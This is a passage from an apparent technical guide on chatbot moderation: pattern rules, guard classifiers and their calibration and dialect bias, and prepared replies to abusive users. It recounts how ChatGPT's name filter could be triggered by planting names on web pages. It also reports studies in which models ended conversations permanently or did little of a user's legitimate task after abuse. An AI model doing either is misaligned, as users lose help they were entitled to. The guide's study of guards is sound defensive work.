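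Patterns can also divide a classifier's broad category into narrower ones. Chirpy Cardinal's classifier recognized complaints, and hand-written regular expressions identified four kinds: that Alexa had misheard, was unclear, was repeating itself, or was asking for private information. The team wrote different replies for each.

Questions about the bot itself also suit pattern rules. "Are you human?" has only a few common wordings, and from July 2027 a companion bot in California must not tell a child that it is human. A rule can match those wordings and send a prepared reply, so the generative model doesn't write the answer. Rarer wordings may still reach the model, so its draft answers must still be checked.

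A list of explicit crisis phrases is also worth including, even though people express suicidal thoughts in too many ways for it to catch them all. The companion bot's policy allows about 50 needless helpline messages for every crisis caught, and even a crude list should produce fewer than that. The list guarantees a response to the plainest messages when the classifier misjudges them, and it doesn't change how the bot handles other messages.

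Pattern lists are still in everyday use, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and China's 2025 standard both pair them with classifiers. They suit sensitive data such as account numbers, which have a fixed format that a short expression can describe completely. Chatbot operators rarely publish their lists, so the best view of a large list comes from network security, where Liu and colleagues counted 11,385 different expressions in Snort's rules in November 2025. Attack traffic often contains telltale strings that change little from one attack to the next, but conversation seldom does.

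### What patterns miss

Paraphrase is the main problem for pattern rules. No version of the stop rule matches "I have to go now". The developers can add that phrase, but users also say "my dinner's ready" or "anyway, lovely talking to you". Even simple answers like "yes" are hard to cover. Paranjape and colleagues report that in Chirpy Cardinal's conversations, a classifier had much higher recall than regular expressions or word lists at recognizing plain positive and negative answers. Developers are even more unlikely to list all the ways of being cruel.

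Speech recognition adds errors that users never made. In one of the Stanford team's examples, a recognizer can transcribe the film title *Ford v Ferrari* as "four v ferrari". The team converted both the user's words and the titles in its database into symbols for sounds, and accepted pairs whose similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This works for titles, where a wrong guess does little harm. In a guard, matching by sound would flag a user who mentions a dam, because "dam" sounds like "damn".

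A list written for one language can also misfire in another. A German list that includes "Gift", which means poison, can flag the English word "gift". Normalization that strips accents turns the Spanish "año", which means year, into "ano", which means anus. Chinese has no spaces between words, so matching whole words requires a program that first splits the text into words, and it can split the text in the wrong places.

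A Russian word list has to account for endings. The name Stalin takes five forms in the singular, depending on its role in the sentence, and a list that contains only the basic form will miss the other four. If the developer lists the stem and accepts any ending, the rule also matches Stalingrad and blocks a schoolchild's question about the battle.

### Yandex's Alice

Yandex, the Russian search company, had to deal with this language when it released the voice assistant Alice on October 10, 2017. In its launch announcement, Yandex promised free-flowing conversation "about anything", produced by a neural network. Misha Bilenko, the company's head of machine intelligence research, told Chatbots Magazine in *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017) that Yandex had "successfully shut out unacceptable responses" with blacklists of terms and phrases. Users could flag anything that got through.

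Yandex's filters let through many harmful replies from its assistant, Alice. The Telegraph's *Russian AI chatbot found supporting Stalin and violence two weeks after launch* (2017) reported that Alice had responded positively to questions about domestic violence and had said that "enemies of the people" must be shot. According to *Russian Voice Assistant Alice Goes Rogue* (2017), Yandex replied that it had tested and filtered the responses for many months.

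Two of Alice's answers suggest why blacklists had so little chance of working. Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* quotes Alice answering "Positively" when a user asked how it viewed America. EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex’s AI assistant takes on Putin* reports that Alice also "felt positively" about the Stalinist repressions of the 1930s. The same word is harmless in the first answer and appalling in the second, which is another example of the yea-sayer effect. A blacklist could not include that word, and one that checked only Alice's replies would have had nothing else to match.

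Yandex also wrote some answers by hand. Bilenko said in December 2017 that this was necessary to keep Alice from being too inappropriate, according to MIT Technology Review's *In Russia, There's an AI Helper That Makes Fun of You*. It isn't clear whether those answers were already in place in October. Either way, a hand-written answer helps only with questions its author expected, and Yandex had invited people to talk about anything.

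Later the company seems to have taken the opposite course. In the summer of 2018, a user asked why Putin lies, and Alice replied that it was a habit. On August 6, EWDN reports, Alice stopped answering questions about Putin and suggested discussing something else or searching on Yandex. This looks like a rule that matches the subject of the question, which is easy to write and hard to evade, though a classifier could have the same effect. In 2024, the head of the Russian president's Human Rights Council complained that neither Alice nor its rival Marusya would say whom Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024).

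### ChatGPT and David Mayer

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the chatbot stopping partway through its answer, deleting the text it had already shown, and displaying "I'm unable to produce a response." The names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. A check on the draft answer would explain why, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, the error appeared even when users asked about "David Mayer" in roundabout ways that avoided typing the name normally.

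Ars Technica tested the names and concluded, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), that the cause was a hard-coded filter on the model's output. It traced the filter's likely origin to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed misconduct by others. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley. OpenAI did not explain the list, but said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". It lifted that block within about a week of the first public reports, but at least five other names stayed on the list.

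A name filter makes sense as a way to meet a legal deadline. Nobody knew how to make the model stop inventing things about a particular person, and a filter on the name blocks every false sentence that contains it, however the model phrases the accusation, though it also blocks the true ones.

A rule that blocks a name affects everyone else who has it. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let anyone stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

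Much of this damage came from the action attached to the rule. ChatGPT showed an error and ended the chat. It could instead have used a prepared reply to say that it doesn't discuss this person and offer to continue with something else. OpenAI could also have narrowed the pattern, for example by blocking Hood's name only near words such as "bribery" or "prison". This would have let most class lists through, but ChatGPT could then have repeated the accusation in words the pattern didn't include.

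## Training and calibrating the classifier layer

A classifier can catch wordings that no pattern includes if it was trained on enough similar messages. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its scores on labeled messages are close to the labels. Labeling takes the most work. If one message in a hundred is unwanted, people have to read 100,000 messages to find a thousand unwanted ones.

### Growing a classifier from a word list

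During the Alexa Prize, Amazon's researchers had a list of about 800 offensive words but no large collection of labeled conversation. *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) describes how they used the list to collect 20 million training sentences from Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums, without labeling any by hand.

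They first calculated the share of words in each of more than 5,000 forums that were on the list. The highest share was 9.7%. They assumed that forums with a high share would also contain offensive sentences with no listed words. They therefore treated the 144 forums above 1% as sources of unwanted sentences, which they call "sensitive", and the 2,802 forums below 0.2% as sources of acceptable ones. They trained a first model on samples from both groups.

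Those labels are crude, since a polite sentence from an offensive forum counts as unwanted. In the second stage, the team therefore chose sentences one by one with the help of a weak classifier trained on a public set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labeled for toxicity. From the worst forums they took 7 million sentences that scored above 0.8 and 3 million that contained a listed word. From the cleanest forums they took 10 million that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed word. Then they trained a new model on all 20 million.

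For the test, they used 5,929 utterances from socialbot conversations, which people had labeled by hand. None of the models had trained on them.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 99.4% | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| Model trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% | 0.1% |
| Model trained on Twitter posts | 49.2% | 65.3% | 23.2% |
| First-stage model (whole forums) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
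| Final model (20 million sentences) | 90.1% | 92.0% | 3.0% |

The final model found nearly four times as many unwanted utterances as the word list it was developed from. It was the only method to detect "why don't you get a life you sicko", which contains no listed word. None of the methods, including the final model, detected "You've done so well for someone with your education level."

A model can outperform the list and the weak classifier used to choose its training data, presumably because the forums added information that neither of them had and many of the wrong labels canceled out over millions of sentences. Reddit is also closer to conversation than Wikipedia comments are. Adding the hand-labeled Wikipedia and Twitter data to the 20 million sentences made almost no difference.

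The method's weakness is that a model can learn what people in offensive forums talk about as well as how they talk. The final model flagged a sentence of the form "X is the capital of Y" (the paper conceals the two place names). Khatri and colleagues count this as a success because the claim would offend some listeners. In a bot that answers geography questions, the same flag could easily be a false alarm.

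In the Twitter training set, 83% of the posts were offensive, compared with 10% of the Wikipedia comments. This difference probably explains much of why the Twitter model flagged almost a quarter of acceptable utterances, while the Wikipedia model flagged hardly any but missed most of the unwanted ones.

### The same model on ordinary traffic

In the socialbot test set, 25.6% of the utterances were unwanted. Suppose that a service has only 1%, and that recall and the false positive rate stay as they were. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are unwanted and 99,000 are acceptable:

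| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 246 | 99 | 71% |
| Final model | 920 | 2,970 | 24% |

The model's precision drops from 90% to 24%. The list's precision drops less, but its figure is uncertain. A precision of 99.4% in the original test implies only two or three false alarms among 4,412 acceptable utterances, a false-alarm rate nearer 0.05% than 0.1%. At the lower rate, the list's precision on the service would be about 83%. The test set is too small to show which rate is right.

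A team can also decide what share of its flags should be correct, then calculate the false positive rate it needs before choosing a threshold. If 1% of traffic is unwanted and the classifier has 92% recall, half of its flags will be correct at a false positive rate of 0.93%, less than a third of the final model's rate. For two-thirds to be correct, the rate must fall to 0.46%. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but Khatri and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so their results don't show how much recall would remain.

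Given these numbers, a match on the list could reasonably block a message, while a flag from the model should lead to something milder, such as a careful answer or another check.

### How much of the conversation to read

A classifier that reads one message at a time needs little compute and little labelling work, but some messages can't be judged from their text alone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send this to a 13-year-old, but so might the child's older sibling while planning a surprise present, and only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases.

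Giving a classifier more text can make it worse, because it may learn to rely on the wrong part of that text. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a guard on 478,532 answers together with their questions. When tested on pairs in which the same question had one safe and one harmful answer, the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In the training data, 98% of harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer.

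Other guards also let the question affect how they judge the answer, to differing degrees. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe answers first with a harmless question and then with a harmful one. The harmful question raised the share of answers that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe by 42 percentage points. The increase was 13 points for Llama Guard 4 and close to zero for two guards with separate instructions for judging answers. A guard with this fault would block the chatbot's refusals and its careful answers to alarming questions.

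Lenin and colleagues fixed most of the problem with 106,043 new training answers. They paired each safe answer with a harmful one that replied to the same question in similar words and at similar length. In one failed attempt, they labeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful answers. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard started to treat whole topics as safe. A team that responds to complaints about false alarms by adding only harmless examples could easily cause the same problem. In another failed attempt, the two answers in each pair came from different generative models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but the average score on public tests barely changed, probably because the guard had learned, in part, to tell the two models' styles apart.

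### Categories, written policies and model size

With a single "unwanted" class, developers can pool all the examples, as Khatri and colleagues did with their seven kinds of unwanted utterance. But the companion bot's policy needs a different threshold for each category, so each category needs its own score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that most guards built on language models first decide whether a message is safe and name a category only if it isn't. Such a guard may classify a message with a faint sign of suicidal thoughts as safe, even though it should be flagged under the policy.

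Most guards also use categories that the developer fixed before training. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, object that the same text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental health platform. Their guard takes a yes-or-no question along with the text, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and computes a score from the relative weight it gives to "yes" and "no". An operator can ask one question for each row of a policy and set a different threshold for each. The drawback is that a policy with eight rows requires eight questions.

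When trained only on public datasets, the classifier found 46% of violations in a set of unfamiliar categories. The team then had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one, such as violence but not kidnapping. Adding 4.4 million of these examples raised recall to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. Blending the versions trained with and without these examples, along with a little of the general-purpose model they were built on, gave 92% precision and 86% recall.

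OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works from a complete written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says the model comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and writes out its reasoning before giving a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when a harm is new or changing, when a harm is too subtle for small classifiers, when developers have too few training examples, and when a good explanation matters more than speed.

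California's rule against flattering a child out of proportion to the context seems to fit the first three conditions. Most operators won't have thousands of labeled examples of excessive flattery by the time the rule applies in July 2027, but they can describe it in a paragraph. For teenage users in general, they can start from the ready-made policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). If the large model is too slow for live use, a team could have it label stored conversations and train a small classifier on those labels, much as Khatri and colleagues did with their weak classifier.

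Small classifiers are often encoders, which convert a text into a list of numbers and compute a score from it without generating any words. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared a 2-billion-parameter encoder guard with a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning first. The encoder was slightly better at judging answers and took 68 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds. The reasoning guard did better on user messages, but nearly all of its lead came from images. When Na had it regenerate its reasoning from scratch, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so the reasoning apparently contributed little to them. This evidence is only suggestive because the two guards have different underlying models.

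Reasoning may help more when the policy is unfamiliar. On Calvi and colleagues' test of new categories, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. But gpt-oss-safeguard is also almost seven times as large, which could explain the difference.

### Guard models in late 2026

Developers usually compare guards by F1, a single number that is low if either precision or recall is low. It is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. For Khatri and colleagues' final model, F1 on unwanted utterances comes to 91%. (Their headline figure of 95.5% also averages in the acceptable class, which is much larger and easier.)

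Llama Guard 4, from Meta, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, both date from 2025 and serve as standard points of comparison, as does gpt-oss-safeguard. Several newer guards are smaller. Lenin and colleagues compiled these F1 scores in November 2026, partly from other developers' reports:

| Model | Parameters | English user messages | English answers | Answers in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 68.9 | 53.4 |
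| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 88.9 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 4 billion | – | 80.2 | – |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | – | – |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | – | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | – | 83.6 | 83.1 |

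In the last column, the scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are only roughly comparable with the others because they come from a slightly different sample. HaloGuard 2.0's score of 83.1 is for a separate multilingual version, since the main version is for English. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 46.

Small guards have caught up with large ones on these tests, but the ranking among the best guards means little. HaloGuard 2.0 leads the larger Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points on English answers. Its developers designed their corrective training data partly around HaloGuard's mistakes on the same six public tests, though they kept the test items out. When they checked 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version, they attributed 19% to wrong labels in the tests and 18% to disagreements over policy.

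Rankings also change from one test to another, so an operator has to test candidates on its own traffic. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model, in its more permissive mode, scored 0.84 on one multilingual set of user messages and 0.52 on another. In one multilingual test in *PGuard* (2026), PolyGuard-Qwen led on user messages and YuFeng-XGuard led on answers.

F1 can also hide how often a guard flags harmless messages. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards on questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 7% of them, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 20%, and a small Granite Guardian model 72%. Llama Guard 4's poor F1 in the table comes largely from harmful messages it misses, so it might still suit an operator who most wants to avoid false alarms.

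These public tests contain far more unwanted text than most services do. In the six tests of English answers, between 17% and 57% of answers are harmful. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model has a false positive rate of 4.3% and recall of 90.5%. If 1% of messages were unwanted, its precision would be about 18% at those rates. Precision in real use would probably be higher, because the acceptable messages in such tests are deliberately difficult, while ordinary messages are mostly about everyday topics.

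### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are actually unwanted, so that nine in ten messages scoring 0.9 are unwanted. A team could then set its thresholds directly from how serious its policy considers each kind of mistake. The companion bot's break-even points, about 2% for crises and two-thirds for politics, would become thresholds of 0.02 and 0.67.

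The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Verdicts are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size. For example, if a guard's verdicts on 80 messages each have 95% confidence and 68 (85%) are correct, the gap is 10 points. If its verdicts on another 20 messages each have 60% confidence and 12 (60%) are correct, the gap is zero. The error across all 100 messages is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

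Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guards on 12 datasets. Even the best averaged 14.4% on user messages and 11.4% on answers, and the researchers consider anything over 10% poor. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, whether right or wrong. Two years later, Lek and colleagues found errors of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. The datasets differ, but the results show no sign of much progress.

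Lek and colleagues blame the way developers train these guards. A guard learns to produce one word, "safe" or "unsafe", so it can rely on any fragment of text that predicts that word. When the team revealed messages a little at a time, several guards jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as a phrase like "credit card details" appeared. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and tries to restore them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption restores the words better, so every part of the text can affect it. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 guards.

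Guards that reason in writing can be even harder to adjust with a threshold. In Na's test, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing. When the false positive rate was held to 1%, about what a service needs if unwanted messages are rare, the guard kept only a tenth of its recall.

Temperature scaling, the simplest fix, adjusts the odds that a score implies. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and a temperature of 2 replaces these with their square root, about 10 to 1, for a new score of 0.91. The team picks the temperature that best fits a sample of labeled messages. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Na's encoder from 4.3% to 1.5%. It makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the order of the messages, so the classifier gets no better at telling them apart. It also can't separate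 scores that are already tied at 1.

A team without labeled messages can use contextual calibration, which means running the guard on text with no content, measuring how far the score leans toward one label, and correcting for that. Liu and colleagues found this very effective for user messages, but temperature scaling was better for answers. Training guards to be less sensitive to wording can also help. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), this cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one dataset.

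A score that was well calibrated in training can be badly wrong on live traffic, because it depends on how common unwanted messages were in the training set. Half of the 20 million sentences in Khatri and colleagues' training set were unwanted. If a classifier is calibrated for such a set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a message is unwanted are 9 to 1. On a service where unwanted messages are outnumbered 99 to 1, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A flag would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being right. This correction assumes that each kind of message looks the same on the service as it did in training, which is never quite true.

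A classifier can perform poorly at its default threshold even when traffic hasn't changed. On one set of answers in Lek and colleagues' comparison, the smallest ShieldGemma model ranked harmful answers above safe ones well, scoring 91 out of 100 on a measure that covers all thresholds. At the default threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 26, presumably because most of the harmful answers scored below 0.5.

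So a team needs labels from its own traffic. A random sample is wasteful when few messages are unwanted, so it makes sense to label a few hundred messages from each range of scores. These invented figures are for a crisis classifier and 100,000 messages:

| Score | Messages | Real crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 400 | 60% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,100 | 15% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6,000 | 3% |
| Below 0.1 | 92,500 | 0.1% |

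The break-even point for crisis help is 2%, and 3% of the messages in the third row are real crises, so the threshold should be 0.1. This choice should be based on the third row's rate rather than the overall precision of 8%. At this threshold, the classifier flags 7,500 messages, of which 585 are real crises, and misses about 93. But showing a helpline number after every thirteenth message would soon annoy people, so the team might prefer to send the third group to a more careful check. The last row is the hardest to fill in because a sample of 300 messages from that group would probably contain no crises, even though the whole group contains about 93.

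### Dialects and languages

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Labelers called fewer of the dialect tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. The labels were therefore part of the problem, and adding more of the same kind would not correct it. A method like Khatri and colleagues' could copy such a bias from a weak classifier into millions of training sentences.

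Later measurements show that the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used small encoder, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. Its scores for hatred of a group were 8.8 times as high. The problem also occurs in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots toward answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were about 4% less accurate on African American Language.

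Raising the threshold for everyone reduces these false alarms but lets through more real abuse, including abuse aimed at speakers of the dialect. A separate threshold for these speakers would require software that guesses each user's dialect. The software would make mistakes, and many users would resent it. It is better to fix the training data by using labelers who know the dialect and adding harmless examples of the words that trigger false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four hate-speech detectors that suggests why this could work. The detectors hardly ever flagged harmless swearing, which is common in training data. They were right about only 18% to 40% of the cases in which people used a slur in a friendly or proud way about their own group, a use that is rare in training data.

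Across languages, missed harm is at least as serious a problem as false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, from a simple word list to two current multilingual guards, using pairs of messages that look alike but differ in what they do. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

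They also warn against reporting only false positives, because a guard that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it and so appear fair to its speakers.

If most of the foreign-language examples in the training data are attacks, the guard may learn to treat another language or alphabet as a sign of harm. The HaloGuard 1.0 team tried to prevent this by including both harmful and harmless messages in all 46 languages.

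Sabadin and colleagues want developers to report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result, but point out that chance alone produces a gap. If a guard's true recall were 90% in each of 11 languages and a team tested it on 200 harmful messages in each, the highest and lowest measured recall would typically differ by about 7 percentage points. To tell whether a gap of that size is real, the team would need several times as many messages per language, preferably written by native speakers.

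## Writing the prepared replies

Many people who get a prepared reply were flagged by mistake. At a threshold of 0.1, the crisis classifier in the earlier example flags about 12 harmless messages for every real crisis. The same reply therefore has to suit both the people the guard is meant to catch and those it flags by mistake.

### Kinds of reply

| Kind | Example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
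| Persona reply | "I'm a chatbot, so I don't get birthdays, but I can help you plan yours." | Questions about the bot, mild insults |
| Evasive reply | "I'd rather not talk about that." | Almost anywhere |
| Change of subject | "So, have you seen any good films lately?" | After another reply |
| Explained refusal | "I don't suggest doses, because the right one depends on your other medicines. A pharmacist can check." | Medical advice |
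| Confrontation | "That's a cruel thing to say, and I won't answer it." | Slurs, sexual abuse |
| Crisis message | "I'm glad you told me. Are you safe right now?" | Suicidal thoughts |

Changing the subject is, strictly speaking, a form of evasion, but it has its own row because it and other forms of evasion have had very different effects in tests.

An evasive reply is the easiest to write, since one line can serve every category. The other kinds work only if the guard can identify the category of the message. The Chirpy Cardinal team labeled the 500 most common offensive messages by hand, which covered 53% of all those it had collected. Paranjape and colleagues list six types: sexual remarks, insults, criticism, inappropriate topics, bodily harm and errors. The bot then used regular expressions to recognize the type, so it could apologize to a user who was only criticizing it and save its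 firmer replies for abuse.

### Taking over the turn and handing it back

In a stack with one generative model, a prepared reply replaces the model's draft. Chirpy Cardinal had many sources of replies, including modules for films, music and news, and chose among them by priority. Every module ran on every turn and returned either nothing or a reply with one of five priorities, the lowest of which was for stock fallback lines. The module already leading the conversation could give its reply a strong or a weak priority for continuing, and a weak one lost to any other module's reply except a fallback line. The offensive-user module used the top priority, which let a module take over from whichever one was leading.

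Other modules could also use the top priority, as the film module did when a user mentioned movies. A hand-written ranking of the modules settled ties. In a design like this, the safety module has to rank first, or the film module might answer an insult that mentions a movie with a cheerful question about film.

In one of the team's examples, a user who has been chatting about cats tells the bot that it isn't very smart. The offensive-user module replies that it knows the user feels frustrated and that it is always trying to get better. This gives the user nothing to respond to, so the module requests a continuation. All the modules then run again to generate questions or remarks that could start a subject, and the system picks one partly at random, favoring the current subject. Here it picks the music module's question about which instrument the user would be, and the user hears both parts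 as a single reply.

Preferring the current subject keeps most conversations coherent, but after a sexual remark it could lead the conversation straight back to whatever prompted the remark. A guard should rule out the current subject if that subject caused the flag.

The system then saves the user's message and the prepared reply. When the generative model next runs, it reads up to about 800 tokens (short pieces of text) of recent conversation, including that reply. The reply helps the model stay consistent, because it is less likely to take up a subject it seems to have just declined. But the history also contains the user's insult, and a few more may follow.

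In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with such a history. In July 2026 they gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code, while a scripted user became more abusive over five messages. None of the 384 replies to the third message ended the conversation for good, but 62 of the 384 to the fifth did. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations this way, and four models never did. Because the insults got worse as the history got longer, the test can't separate their effects. A team that wants to avoid such endings could replace each insult in the saved history with a neutral note that the user was rude. After a possible crisis message, though, the model needs the user's exact words.

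A prepared reply also leaves unanswered any reasonable request that came with the insult. Models differ widely in how they handle such requests on their own. In their final replies, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 always offered further help, but did any work on the task in only 8 and 7 of 48 conversations, respectively. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44. A stack could set a limit and still help by sending a prepared line about the user's tone, followed by the model's answer once it passes the answer check.

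### What abusive users do next

The Stanford team tested eight replies to offensive messages from Alexa customers and counted how often the user offended again in the same conversation. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports a later, larger test of the same eight replies, which ran from May to August 2020 and collected 13,276 offensive conversations.

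The evasive line was "I'd rather not talk about that." The confrontation told users that their remark was inappropriate, and the empathetic reply began "If I could talk about it I would". These are the shares of users who offended again:

| Reply | Paranjape and colleagues | Li, Soylu and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Evasion with the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Evasion and a new subject | 58.3% | 46.6% |
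| Evasion with the user's name and a new subject | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Asking why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with the user's name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
| Confrontation and a new subject | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Empathy and a new subject | 46.1% | 43.2% |

In the first test, using the user's name had the largest effect. It lowered the rate by 16 points when the bot evaded and by 24 points when the bot also changed the subject. Changing the subject had no effect on its own. When the bot asked why, using the name raised the rate by 12 points. The team suspected that hearing their name made users defend themselves, which prolonged the argument.

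The second test almost reversed this. Changing the subject halved the rate, while using the user's name helped only when the reply also changed the subject, and then by 6 points. The papers don't explain the change. The second study counted repeat offenses using a broad list of offensive phrases, which might have raised its figures, but that can't explain why the rates fell for three of the four replies that changed the subject. The safest conclusion, supported by both tests, is that evasion worked best when the reply used the user's name and changed the subject, and that asking why was a poor choice.

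Even the benefit of using the user's name is uncertain, because the bot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be friendlier to begin with.

A low rate of repeat offenses may mean that users left, not that they calmed down. In the second test, when the bot gave an evasive reply without offering a new subject, the few users who didn't offend again left after about one more turn. When the bot also offered a new subject, users who didn't offend again kept talking for another 13.5 turns on average.

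Empathetic replies did slightly better than evasive ones when both also changed the subject. The difference in the larger test was only 3.5 points, and Li, Soylu and Manning want more data before relying on it. In *Voices that Care Differently*, Chin and Yi (2022) studied the feelings of 98 people who each talked to two voice agents. One agent showed "other-oriented" empathy, the psychologists' term for attention to another person's feelings, and the other showed "self-oriented" empathy, or attention to one's own. Overall, the other-oriented agent drew more of the moral emotions that earlier research links to less verbal aggression, and users thought it was more capable. About a third of the participants preferred the self-oriented agent. The main result was the same whether or not the agent had a face, and whether or not its expression changed.

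The experiment measured feelings, so it can't show that anyone would have stopped abusing a bot at home. The self-oriented style is also a problem for persona replies, because "That hurt my feelings" suggests that the bot is conscious. From July 2027, a companion bot in California may not claim to a child that it is conscious.

### Whether evasion condones abuse

Other people may hear the exchange, and they judge the reply differently from the person who provoked it. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) examines how outsiders rate replies to sexual harassment. The researchers condensed the abuse in 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical messages, sent these to commercial assistants and other chatbots, and collected 2,441 replies. They then asked 472 crowd workers to rate how acceptable the replies would be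 in a workplace, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", scored highest at 0.48. Silence scored 0.45, telling the user off 0.42, and deliberately changing the subject 0.41. Flirting and insulting the user back both scored 0.34. Individual ratings varied more than these averages, so the order in the middle means little.

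The best-rated reply depended on the type of abuse and on the rater. Avoiding a direct answer scored highest after sexual demands (0.48) but poorly after questions about the bot's gender or sexuality (0.38). Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.31, compared with about 0.43 to 0.45 from younger groups. The commercial assistants rarely used polite refusal, the reply people liked best. Cortana used it 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

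Li, Soylu and Manning warn against adopting evasion merely because it works. Alexa has a female voice by default, and more than half of the offensive messages were sexual. An evasive reply doesn't tell users that the remark was wrong, and they may conclude that such remarks also go unnoticed in real life. Dinan and colleagues also caution that a low rate of repeat offenses may not be enough. The empathetic line is arguably worse, because it tells someone who has just made a sexual demand that the bot would comply if it could.

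A bot can say that a remark was out of line without causing many more repeat offenses or much shorter conversations, as long as it then changes the subject. In each of the Stanford tests, confrontation and evasion led to almost the same rate of repeat offenses when both replies came with a new subject. In the larger test, users who didn't offend again stayed for 12.3 turns after a confrontation and 13.5 after an evasion. These results don't support the usual argument for evasion, which is that confronting people provokes them.

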